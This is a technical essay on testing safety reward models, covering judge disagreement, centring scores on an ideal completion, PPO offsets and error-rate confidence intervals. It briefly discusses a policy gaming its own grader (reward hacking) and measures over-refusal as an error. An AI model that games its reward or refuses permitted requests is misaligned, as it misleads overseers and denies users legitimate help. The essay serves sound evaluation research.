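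One of these comparisons used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the policy trained with rule-based rewards, the share of completions rated safe was 96.03% using the propositions, 95.90% using OpenAI's moderation model and 95.19% using Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. This close agreement is good evidence that the policy hadn't just learned to score well on its own grader. The policy trained only for helpfulness wrote unsafe completions more often, and the same three tools differed by 16 points on it, giving 69.34%, 73.70% and 85.67%.

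These precautions address only part of the objection. Most of them need a trained policy, so they can't support a ranking test meant to be run before training. Only the Gold set checks the grader directly before then, but Mu and colleagues had tuned the grader on it.

### Where judges disagree

Using a different grader would remove the circularity, but only if the two graders agree on what they are looking for. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) on four safety benchmarks. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, sorted more than 7 million responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

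The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B, they put the over-refusal rate on one benchmark at 8.61% and 8.71%, but the harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference. The judges disagreed mostly on borderline responses, such as partial disclaimers, indirect help and warnings followed by an answer.

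The audit's design exaggerates the contrast. The correlations appear to compare rates for whole models, not labels for single responses. Many of the rates of harmful compliance are close to zero, so a few disputed responses can greatly weaken a correlation. The judges did much better on individual responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.785 and 0.828 on the two largest benchmarks. Both judges were also among the audited models, so each graded some of its own responses.

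The human check is hard to make sense of. One of the researchers inspected 50 "disagreement cases" from the XSTest benchmark and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These add up to 88, so both judges must have matched the researcher, and therefore each other, in at least 38 of the 50 cases. The paper also reports a kappa of 1.000 on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to inspect.

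Other work supports the finding that refusals are easier to label than harmful answers, though with a smaller gap. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges matched the main ones on 94.3 to 95.0% of refusal labels and 84.8 to 91.2% of compliance labels. Agreement on compliance was lower in *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety benchmark for Bangla. Its two judges agreed on whether a response complied in 48.2% of cases, mainly because they applied "complied" differently to answers that were partial or redirected the user. They agreed on whether the model had behaved correctly in 81.9% of cases.

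That looks more like a badly defined question than a limit on what judges can do. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 between two judges on whether a response complied. However, the sample had only 140 responses, and the judges gave exactly the same harm score in just 63.0% of cases. Agreement also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found much more meaningful agreement on violence and extremism than on operational misuse, where judges often gave the same label mainly because one label was very common.

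Some of this disagreement does not affect the ranking test of Mu and colleagues. The error rate only compares ideal completions with the rest, so a warning followed by half a recipe can be labelled flawed or disallowed without changing the result. Disagreement matters a great deal under the later policy described by Yuan and colleagues, where the ideal answer to a dual-use question is itself partial. Two judges with different views on how much such an answer should reveal would disagree about which completion should rank highest.

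### Checking the labels

A developer can start by relabelling the test with a grader that was not used in the filter or the reward, preferably one from another company. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents, used a similar check. Its main judge came from the same developer as one of the models under study, so a judge from a different developer rejudged that model's 125 responses to harmful requests. The developer should also make the labelling cut-off public, because moving it can change the results. In the same study, the average harm rate across seven models fell from 74.5% to 59.5% when borderline answers no longer counted as harmful.

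An independent grader has its own biases. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that humans had already compared and had a language model compare them again using safety rules. They then trained reward models on each set of labels. With 5,000 pairs, replacing the human labels with the model's raised accuracy on questions that a model should refuse from 72.8% to 90.1%, but lowered it on safe questions with alarming words from 94.0% to 89.6%. Because the answers came from the same dataset, changing the labeller was enough to push the reward model towards refusal.

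So people need to check a sample too. OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from humans to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify bias, and recommends considering a combination of the two. In a blind audit, the labellers see the prompt, the completion and the written rules, but not the completion's intended class or the grader's estimates. They should also choose the response type themselves. If 300 randomly chosen completions contain no wrong label, the true share of wrong labels is probably below 1%.

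The sample should include drafts that the filter removed. In the invented example, nearly all the judgmental refusals left in the test are labelled correctly, so an audit of the finished set would find few errors. An audit of 200 drafts from before filtering would find about 20 that the grader had graded incorrectly.

Labellers also need rules for borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tells its automated judge to count a response as compliance if it gives the requested instructions after a disclaimer or within a fictional story, and as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the usable details. A developer might choose different rules, but should set them before labelling starts.

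Finally, a developer should report a separate error rate for prompts whose response type is disputed. An overall rate of about 3% could come from 1% on 780 undisputed prompts and 20% on 100 disputed ones. Fixing the errors on the disputed prompts may take a clearer behaviour policy instead of a better reward. A developer could also score these prompts under both response types, as long as each set of completions includes an ideal one for each type.

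## Subtracting the ideal completion's score to compare across prompts

Once a developer has checked the labels, the reward model can score the completions. The raw scores are awkward to read, because their typical level can vary a lot from one prompt to the next. Here are invented scores for two prompts that call for a hard refusal:

| Completion | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: brief refusal | 2.0 | −3.0 |
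| Flawed: long-winded refusal | 1.4 | −3.5 |
| Flawed: judgmental refusal | 1.1 | −2.8 |
| Disallowed: forbidden content | −0.5 | −4.2 |

Prompt A's disallowed completion scores 2.5 points higher than prompt B's ideal one. This isn't an error, because the policy answers one prompt at a time. It never has to choose between a bomb recipe for one user and a refusal for another, so only comparisons within a column matter.

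To put both columns on a common footing, subtract the score of the ideal completion from every score in its column. The result is the reference-centred score:

reference-centred score(p, c) = reward(p, c) − reward(p, ideal completion to p)

| Completion | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: brief refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed: long-winded refusal | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Flawed: judgmental refusal | −0.9 | +0.2 |
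| Disallowed: forbidden content | −2.5 | −1.2 |

For both prompts, zero now means that a completion scored as well as the ideal one. A positive score is an error, and the only positive score here is for the judgmental refusal to prompt B. This error was easy to miss among the raw scores, where −2.8 looks low. The disallowed completions come last on both prompts, although the margin is only about half as large on prompt B.

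For a reward model trained on comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula converts these differences into the probability that a judge would prefer a completion to the ideal one. That probability is 35% for a centred score of −0.6, 8% for −2.5 and 55% for +0.2. The conversion doesn't apply cleanly to the total reward, because the rule-based part doesn't come from fitting such probabilities.

### Why the level differs between prompts

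Centring removes the prompt offset, which is the part of a reward that is the same for every completion to one prompt. Offsets arise because training on pairs does nothing to pin them down. Take any function f that depends only on the prompt and add it to the reward, so that r′(p, c) = r(p, c) + f(p). For two completions a and b to the same prompt,

r′(p, a) − r′(p, b) = [r(p, a) + f(p)] − [r(p, b) + f(p)] = r(p, a) − r(p, b)

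The two rewards therefore have the same training loss under the Bradley-Terry formula, and no number of comparisons could show which is right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), a paper on training policies from comparisons without a separate reward model, calls two such rewards equivalent.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) gives the same result in terms of the training signal. Each pair pushes the chosen completion's score up and the other's down by the same amount. These pushes add up to zero over all the completions to a prompt, so the signal doesn't favor raising or lowering their scores together. The overall level of the scores is a by-product of where the network started and what it learned from other prompts.

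The by-product can be large. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured what share of the variation in reward scores lies between prompts rather than within them. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human ratings, that share was 34 to 64% for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings it was about zero, so people didn't find the answers to some prompts consistently better than the answers to others. Replacing every prompt with the same fixed instruction left much of the variation between prompts in place, so part of it must come from what answers to the same prompt have in common, presumably their subject and format.

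The rule-based reward can add to these differences in the total reward. For example, an ideal hard refusal might earn 4 points from the rules, and an ideal answer to a safe question only 2. Subtracting the ideal completion's score removes this difference too.

### The best policy ignores the offset

The offset also has no effect on the policy that training is aiming for. Written out in full, the best policy under the KL penalty gives completion c the probability

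π*(c | p) = π₀(c | p) × e^(r(p, c)/β) / Z(p)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and Z(p) is the sum of π₀(c | p) × e^(r(p, c)/β) over all completions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now replace r with r + f. The top of the fraction gains a factor of e^(f(p)/β). Every term in Z(p) gains the same factor, and so does their sum:

π₀(c | p) × e^(r(p, c)/β) × e^(f(p)/β) / [Z(p) × e^(f(p)/β)] = π*(c | p)

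The factor cancels and the best policy stays the same, which Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma. Adding f(p) changes the reward by the same amount whatever the policy writes, so the policy can't increase that amount by changing its behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that prompt A's four completions are the only possible ones, all equally likely at the start, and that β is 1. The raw scores give them weights of 7.39, 4.06, 3.00 and 0.61, or probabilities of 49%, 27%, 20% and 4%. The centred scores give weights of 1, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.08, and the same probabilities. For prompt B, both sets of scores give 32%, 19%, 39% and 10%. The judgmental refusal is the most probable answer, although it outscores the ideal completion by only 0.2.

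### Offsets during training

The cancellation holds for the exact optimum, but training algorithms only approach it using samples. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to the rewards leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but affects PPO. Two reward models with identical information about preferences can therefore produce different policies.

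PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and it reinforces completions that do better than predicted. The critic has to learn each prompt's offset, although the offset doesn't indicate which completion is best. Early in training, a critic that predicts about −1 for every prompt would lead PPO to reinforce prompt A's disallowed completion, which scores above the prediction, and discourage prompt B's ideal completion, which scores below it. These mistaken updates add noise until there are enough samples for them to cancel, which they do because a constant error in the prediction affects all completions to a prompt equally.

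Some methods avoid the critic by sampling several completions for each prompt and estimating the expected reward from that group. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) lists RLOO, GRPO and GSPO as examples. If such a method subtracts the group's mean, the offset cancels because it is part of both every score and the mean. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on reward prediction for coding agents, includes a short proof.

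Offsets do more harm when a developer limits rewards across a whole batch. One rule tested in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) clips every reward to within one standard deviation of the running mean. The eight raw scores above have a mean of −1.19 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so the rule would limit them to between −3.50 and 1.13. On prompt A, the ideal completion and the long-winded refusal would both score 1.13, and the judgmental refusal would score 1.10. On prompt B, the disallowed completion would rise to −3.50, the same score as the long-winded refusal. The reward model ranked all of these completions correctly, but clipping would erase the distinctions because the offsets had pushed the scores to the edges of the allowed range.

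Standardising across the batch (subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the overall standard deviation) at least preserves the order, but the offsets inflate the standard deviation. If the two prompts had the same average score, the standard deviation of the eight scores would be 0.76 instead of 2.31, so the offsets shrink every gap to a third of its size without them. With β unchanged, the KL penalty then has more weight relative to the reward.

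A function that squeezes rewards into a fixed range is sensitive to offsets too. The logistic function turns prompt A's ideal and disallowed scores into 0.88 and 0.38, but prompt B's into 0.05 and 0.01, leaving almost no difference to learn from. Subtracting the ideal completion's score first changes prompt B's values to 0.50 and 0.23. Fu and colleagues compared several functions of this kind in PPO runs with a small open model, Gemma2-2B, and those centred on a reference answer consistently beat the uncentred ones.

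However, the full comparison suggests that most of the benefit probably came from keeping the rewards within bounds rather than from centring them. The favoured method, a logistic function of the centred reward, produced a policy with a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8% against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The policy trained on the unmodified reward had a win rate of 0.1%. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum, with no reference for each prompt, reached 67.0%. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its having no critic that large rewards could destabilise.

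### The histograms of Mu and colleagues

Hundreds of prompts produce too many scores to read column by column, so Mu and colleagues plot a histogram for each tier. They centre the rewards first, because different prompts may have different base rewards. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, the helpful-only reward model didn't separate perfect refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content. Adding the rule-based reward separated the tiers in the right order, with ideal completions highest and disallowed ones lowest.

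In a plot like this, centring puts every ideal completion at zero. Any completion from another tier that falls to the right of zero is an error, and if a tier is split evenly around zero, its completions beat the ideal one half of the time. The distance to the left of zero shows by how much the ideal completion won. The plot also shows whether disallowed completions tend to score below flawed ones. The error rate measures neither of these.

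The first result is unsurprising for a reward model that never saw an unsafe request in training. It would have been more worrying if the disallowed completions had scored far above the ideal ones, because the rules would then have had to overcome a consistent preference for harmful answers. The clean separation in the total reward deserves some caution, because the grader that produced it had also filtered the completions.

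Without centring, such a histogram or a simple average could mislead badly. Suppose that prompt B were a safe question with no disallowed completion. The two ideal completions in the example average −0.5, and the one remaining disallowed completion also scores −0.5. The reward model would seem unable to tell the tiers apart, even though it scores the disallowed completion 2.5 points below the ideal one on the only prompt that has both. This can easily happen when a test set mixes safe and unsafe requests, because there is often no disallowed way to answer a safe one.

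### Scale, noise and odd references

Centring makes scores easier to read but doesn't make the test stricter. Subtracting the same number from two scores can't change which is higher, so the error rate stays the same.

Subtracting the ideal completion's score also doesn't remove differences of scale between prompts. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on prompt A as on prompt B, the centred scores are also spread twice as widely. The disallowed completions at −2.5 and −1.2 might then be equally bad relative to the spread of scores on their own prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², which affects how fast a policy learns but not how accurately the rewards rank completions.

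Centring also adds noise. A completion's score depends partly on accidents of wording, which we can treat as independent noise with the same variance s² for every completion. A centred score contains the noise of two completions, its own and the ideal one's, so

variance of a centred score = s² + s² = 2s²

If the noise in each raw score is independent with variance s², the noise in a centred score has variance 2s², so its standard deviation is 41% larger than a raw score's. The three centred scores for one prompt share the noise of the same ideal completion, so the noise in any two of them has covariance s² and correlation s²/(2s²) = 0.5. If the ideal completion scores too low by chance, all three centred scores are too high, so they provide less evidence than three independent scores would.

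Within one tier, centring removes the variation in the offsets but adds the noise in the ideal completion's score, so the histogram becomes narrower only if the offsets vary more than that noise does. The shares of 34 to 64% that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found don't settle whether this is usually the case, because the variation within their prompts includes real differences in quality. But the shares are close enough to half that a developer shouldn't assume centring will narrow the histogram.

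The shared reference can also create or hide errors. Suppose prompt B's ideal refusal contains a clumsy phrase that lowers its score by 0.5 points. Without the phrase it would score −2.5, the centred scores of the others would be −1.0, −0.3 and −1.7, and none of them would outscore the ideal refusal. The raw table doesn't show whether the judgmental refusal scores too high or the ideal refusal scores too low. When several completions to one prompt outscore the ideal one, the ideal completion is therefore worth reading first.

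A developer could write several ideal completions for each prompt and subtract their average score. With m ideal completions, under the same assumptions, the variance of a centred score falls to s²(1 + 1/m) and the correlation to 1/(m + 1). For four completions, these values are 1.25s² and 0.2. Writing more than one is probably unnecessary for hard refusals, which are short and similar. Ideal answers to safe questions can differ greatly in length and content, so a single one is a less reliable reference.

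Averaging the ideal completions' scores slightly changes the meaning of zero, since a flawed completion could outscore one ideal completion and still fall below the average of all four. Comparing each completion with each ideal one separately is better for counting errors.

### Other reference points

Every method that subtracts one number per prompt removes the offset. What differs is the meaning of zero. With the ideal completion as the reference, zero marks the line between a correct comparison and an error, and none of the common alternatives has that property. Here are the two prompts again, first with the mean of their four completions subtracted, then standardised by dividing the result by the standard deviation of the four:

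| Completion | A, minus mean | B, minus mean | A, standardised | B, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: brief refusal | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Flawed: long-winded refusal | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Flawed: judgmental refusal | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Disallowed: forbidden content | −1.5 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

Both flawed refusals to prompt A now have positive scores, although the reward model ranked them correctly. A reader has to go back to the ideal completion's row to find the errors.

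In training, the usual reference is the mean score of several answers sampled from a policy. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample answers from the model before reinforcement learning begins and subtract their mean score from the reward of each new completion to the same prompt. A completion then gets zero if it scores the same as those earlier answers did on average. On prompts about harmlessness, their policy beat one trained with ordinary PPO in 32.4% of comparisons, lost in 14.7% and tied in the rest. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and people decided those it left open.

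Subtracting a fixed number per prompt can't change the best policy, as the derivation above shows, so the improvement must come from how PPO optimizes the policy. Shen and colleagues claim lower variance as one benefit. They also argue that the method reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, but their proof of this assumes that every reward is either 0 or 1.

If a test uses the policy's own answers as the reference, its results depend on the policy. The same flawed completion could score above zero against a weak policy and below zero against a strong one, with no change in the reward model. Fu and colleagues included a variant in their comparison that uses an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference answers' scores instead of a typical score. This is closer to using an ideal completion, but it still depends on where the answers came from.

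Subtracting a reference mean can make comparisons across prompts worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from the original HelpSteer dataset, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of answers with the highest reward scores. With raw scores, the kept answers had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33 for the six reward models, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the mean score of twelve separately generated answers to the same prompt lowered this average for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts in this dataset had better answers than others, and the offsets partly reflected that. A developer who also filters training data with the reward model should therefore use the raw scores for filtering.

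A human demonstration could serve as the ideal completion. Annotators supplied Mu and colleagues with suitable ideal completions, but the researchers used them for training, not for centring. A human-written reference doesn't have to pass the grader's filter, but it wouldn't get the small bonus that reward models give to text from their own base model. Flawed completions written by that model would therefore score too high relative to the reference.

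The simplest choice is a global zero point, which means subtracting one number, such as the average reward over the whole dataset, from every score. This preserves the differences between prompts, so it helps only if scores are already comparable across prompts. Training on ratings instead of pairs can make them comparable, because a reward model that has to predict a rating of 3 loses accuracy if its scores for that prompt shift by 5 points.

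Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training otherwise identical reward models with and without the average rating of each prompt's answers as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with the target selected answers rated 0.12 points higher across prompts. The model without it ranked slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). Comparability across prompts is evidently a separate quality that a ranking test within prompts can't measure.

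Standardised scores, in the last two columns of the table, remove differences in scale as well as offset. *VeriGate* (2026), which uses them to train policies on rewards for individual reasoning steps, proves that they stay the same if all the rewards for a prompt are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one. This removes too much for a test, where the size of the gaps between completions matters. The two disallowed completions have almost the same standardised score, −1.6 and −1.5, although one scored 2.5 points below its ideal completion and the other only 1.2. Standardising would produce the same spread even if all four completions scored within a hundredth of a point of each other, so a reward model that barely distinguishes a refusal from a recipe would seem to separate them as clearly as one that scores them far apart.

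## Computing the pairwise error rate and its uncertainty

Once the scores are centred, every error is a positive number, and the pairwise error rate is the share of positive numbers. For each test prompt p, pair the ideal completion with each non-ideal completion c. If N is the number of such pairs over all prompts, then

pairwise error rate = (number of pairs in which reward(p, c) > reward(p, ideal completion to p)) / N

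Prompts A and B above have three non-ideal completions each, so N is 6. Only the judgmental refusal to prompt B outscores its ideal completion, which gives an error rate of 1/6, or 16.7%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

The error rate uses only three of the five pairs with a definite order, those that include the ideal completion. Mu and colleagues leave out the other two, which compare a flawed completion with the disallowed one, because they want to measure only correct behaviour. They do use those two pairs when fitting the reward's weights.

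The definition above doesn't count a tie as an error, so a reward that gave every completion the same score would have an error rate of 0%. Counting each tie as half an error fixes this by giving that reward a rate of 50%. Exact ties are rare among unrounded scores, but rounding and clipping create them. The clipping rule in the previous section gave prompt A's ideal completion and its long-winded refusal the same score, 1.13. Counting that tie as half an error raises the rate for the two prompts from 16.7% to 25%.

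Labels can tie as well. Two ideal completions to the same prompt have no right order, so the pair should be dropped, just as Frick and colleagues drop comparisons that human voters called a tie. Malik and colleagues instead use such cases as a further test. Part of their benchmark has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. A developer who writes several ideal completions per prompt could run the same check.

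### Error rates by grader size

Mu and colleagues report the error rate of the total reward for four sizes of grader, with standard errors:

| Grader | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 5.18 ± 0.68% | 23.23 ± 3.01% | 32.67 ± 1.45% |
| Small | 0.85 ± 0.28% | 3.54 ± 1.32% | 17.33 ± 1.17% |
| Medium | 0.57 ± 0.23% | 1.01 ± 0.71% | 5.43 ± 0.70% |
| Large | 0.28 ± 0.16% | 0.51 ± 0.51% | 1.52 ± 0.38% |

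Larger graders do better on every response type, and compliance is the hardest type at every size. The comparison probably makes the largest grader look slightly better than it is, because it seems that grader was used to help choose the test completions.

The smallest grader's mean accuracy on the Gold set was 43.78%, worse than a coin toss, yet the reward built on it misranked only 5.18% of the hard-refusal comparisons. This can happen because the accuracy figure turns each of the grader's probabilities into a yes or a no, while the rule-based reward uses the probability itself. The fitted weights can rank completions as long as the probabilities differ between the tiers.

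For instance, a grader might put the probability of judgmental language at 0.90 for a polite refusal and 0.94 for a scolding one. Rounded to yes or no, both answers would be yes, which is wrong for the polite refusal. But a weight of −50 turns the difference of 0.04 into a 2-point lead for the polite refusal. Exactly reversed probabilities would be as useful as accurate ones, because the weight would change sign. A probability is useless only if it stays the same across the tiers.

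The fitting procedure looks for such differences. For each pair with a definite order, Mu and colleagues compute the loss

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse completion − total reward of the better completion)

and choose the weights that make its average as small as possible. The loss for a pair is zero once the better completion leads by at least 1 point. The fit for hard refusals has 20 features to draw on, so several weak signals can add up to a reliable one. Weights that lean on tiny differences may not carry over to text from another source, though, so 5.18% is no reason to trust the smallest grader in training.

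The fitting helps much less on safe requests, where an ideal answer often differs from a flawed one in being complete and accurate. A very small model may give both answers nearly the same probability, and changing the weight on that probability then won't help rank them.

### The counts behind the percentages

An error rate of 0.28% sounds precise, but it rests on very few errors. Mu and colleagues don't publish the counts, but we can infer them from the rates and standard errors. The usual formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language model evaluations, reduces for an error rate e measured on n comparisons to

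standard error = √(e(1 − e) / (n − 1))

When errors are rare, this is close to √(e/n). Dividing the rate by it gives √(ne), and ne is the number of errors. So the number of errors is roughly the square of the rate divided by its standard error. For the largest grader that gives

- hard refusal: (0.28 / 0.16)² ≈ 3
- soft refusal: (0.51 / 0.51)² = 1
- compliance: (1.52 / 0.38)² = 16

Dividing each count by its rate gives the approximate number of comparisons, and the figures for the smaller graders narrow it down:

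| Response type | Comparisons | Errors: XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 1,061 | 55 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Soft refusal | 198 | 46 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance | 1,050 | 343 | 182 | 57 | 16 |

These counts are inferred, but they reproduce all twelve published rates and their standard errors. The totals are somewhat lower than three comparisons per test prompt would give, which is 1,266 for hard refusals, 249 for soft refusals and 1,125 for compliance. Some completions may have failed a filter or counted as ideal themselves, which would leave nothing to compare.

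One error in 198 comparisons is compatible with a wide range of true error rates. To find the upper end, ask how high the true rate p could be before one error or none becomes implausibly lucky. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval sets the limit where that much luck has a probability of 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ + 198p(1 − p)¹⁹⁷ = 0.025

The solution is about 2.8%, more than five times the measured rate. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the exact intervals for the largest grader are 0.06% to 0.82% for hard refusals, 0.01% to 2.8% for soft refusals and 0.9% to 2.5% for compliance. So we can't tell from the table whether this grader's reward is really better at soft refusals than at compliance.

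The more familiar interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable here. For soft refusals it runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes plausible rates above 1.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software provides, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. They consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. For one error in 198, the choice makes little difference because all three methods put the upper limit at about 2.8%.

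Their warning is about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, but it also applies to the hard refusals because their 1,061 comparisons produced only three errors. The familiar formula gives an upper limit of 0.60% on the error rate, and the exact method gives 0.82%.

A test with no errors needs its own formula, since its standard error is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent comparisons without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. If the largest grader's reward had made no errors on the 198 soft-refusal comparisons, the true rate could still have been 1.5%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000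 comparisons without an error. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The medical guide also includes the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. A developer should ask the same about a ranking test that found no errors, because zero errors on completions that are easy to tell apart is weak evidence that the reward model ranks harder ones correctly.

### Comparing two rewards on the same completions

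Developers usually want to know whether one version of the reward is better than another. Miller recommends making use of the fact that both versions score the same completions. Only the comparisons that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better.

On hard refusals, the Medium grader makes six errors (0.57%) and the Large grader makes three (0.28%), a difference that could easily be luck. If Medium makes all three of Large's errors plus three of its own, the two differ on only three comparisons, and Large is right on all of them. Two equally good graders would produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time. If the errors don't overlap, the two differ on nine comparisons and Large is right on six, which is even weaker evidence that Large is better.

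For compliance, the larger grader makes 16 errors and the smaller one makes 57. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, however the errors overlap, so this is good evidence that the larger grader helps with safe requests. The test has too few refusal comparisons to show a difference there.

The same method can be used for the most basic comparison, which is between the total reward and the helpful-only reward model alone. Mu and colleagues found that adding the rule-based reward greatly reduced the error rate for all three response types.

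### Three comparisons share one ideal completion

These calculations treat every comparison as a separate piece of evidence, although the comparisons for each prompt share an ideal completion. If ρ is the correlation between errors on the same prompt, then with three comparisons per prompt

true variance of the error rate = variance assuming independence × (1 + 2ρ)

If ρ is 0, the standard error is what the simple formula gives. If ρ is 1, the three comparisons always succeed or fail together, and the standard error is √3, or about 1.73, times as large.

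Suppose a test has 400 prompts, 1,200 comparisons and 12 errors. The error rate is 1%, and the simple standard error is 0.29 percentage points. That standard error is about right if the errors fall on 12 different prompts. But if the reward model got all three comparisons wrong on four prompts, the errors amount to four independent failures in 400 prompts, and the standard error is 0.50 points.

Miller gives a formula that makes this correction without assuming a value for ρ. Let s be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let e be the error rate. Then

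corrected variance = simple variance + (1/N²) × sum of (sᵢ − e)(sⱼ − e)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different comparisons i and j that belong to the same prompt, counted in both orders. Errors that cluster on a few prompts make the sum large. In Miller's own examples, the correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. With three comparisons per prompt it can't do more than multiply it by 1.73.

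Another way is to resample by prompt, known as the cluster bootstrap. It needs no formula and works for any summary of the ranking:

1. From a test of 400 prompts, draw 400 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep all of its comparisons.
3. Compute the error rate of this new set.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

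Resampling single comparisons instead of prompts would treat comparisons from the same prompt as if they were independent. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, measured how this kind of error affects confidence intervals in a study of blood tests for pigs, where each animal gives several samples. They estimated the chance that a positive sample scores above a negative one, which, like the pairwise error rate, measures ranking. In simulations with six samples per animal and substantial differences between animals, 95% intervals from resampling single samples contained the true value only 55 to 82% of the time. Resampling whole animals raised this to about 94%.

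But resampling can only repeat errors that are already in the data. With one error, over a third of the resampled sets contain none, and the interval for soft refusals ends at about 1.5% instead of 2.8%. With no errors, both ends of the interval are zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples.

When errors are few, a safe alternative is to count the prompts that had an error. If all 83 soft-refusal prompts were in the test, one of them had an error, and the exact 95% interval for the share of prompts with an error extends up to 6.5%. This method assumes only that the prompts are independent. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate, which varies around the overall rate. In their simulations of grouped questions, it was the only method that achieved its nominal coverage. They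 generated the data from the same model, which gave it an advantage, but it generally did no worse than the standard formula when they changed the assumptions.

None of these intervals account for wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists six mislabelled prompts in the safety set of RewardBench 2, even though people had checked every example by hand. In one, the supposedly correct completion refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds, and a rejected one writes harmless fan fiction. Six out of 450 is 1.3%, about as large as the error rates a good reward model should have.

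The intervals also assume that nobody has used the test set to make choices about the reward. Mu and colleagues set the penalty on large weights to the highest value that didn't raise the error rate on the test set. One choice like that does little harm. But a developer who tries fifty versions of the reward and reports the best one will get an error rate that is too low, and should measure that version again on prompts not used to select it.

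### Other summaries of the same ranking

The pairwise error rate is only one way to summarise a ranked set. The main alternatives look like this for the two example prompts:

| Summary | Prompts A and B | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the ideal completion wins | 5 of 6 | 50% |
| Prompts on which it beats all three others | 1 of 2 | 25% |
| Prompts with the full target ranking | 1 of 2 | 8.3% |
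| Pairs in which a flawed completion beats the disallowed one | 4 of 4 | 50% |

The second row is best-of-four accuracy, which RewardBench 2 uses. *RMGAP* reports it alongside pairwise accuracy, and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of harm, has separate test sets for comparing pairs and for picking the best answer from a longer list. Best-of-four accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy and suits a reward model that has to pick one answer out of several, because only the top-ranked answer is used.

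If every prompt has three comparisons, the share of failed prompts is between one and three times the pairwise error rate. The two are equal if errors always come in threes, and the share of failed prompts is three times as high if no two errors share a prompt. The largest grader's 16 errors on safe requests therefore affected between 6 and 16 prompts. The best safety score on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard is 96.9%, counted by prompt, which implies a pairwise error rate between 1.0% and 3.1%. Because 97% accuracy means something different for pairs than for prompts, a developer should always say which one it refers to.

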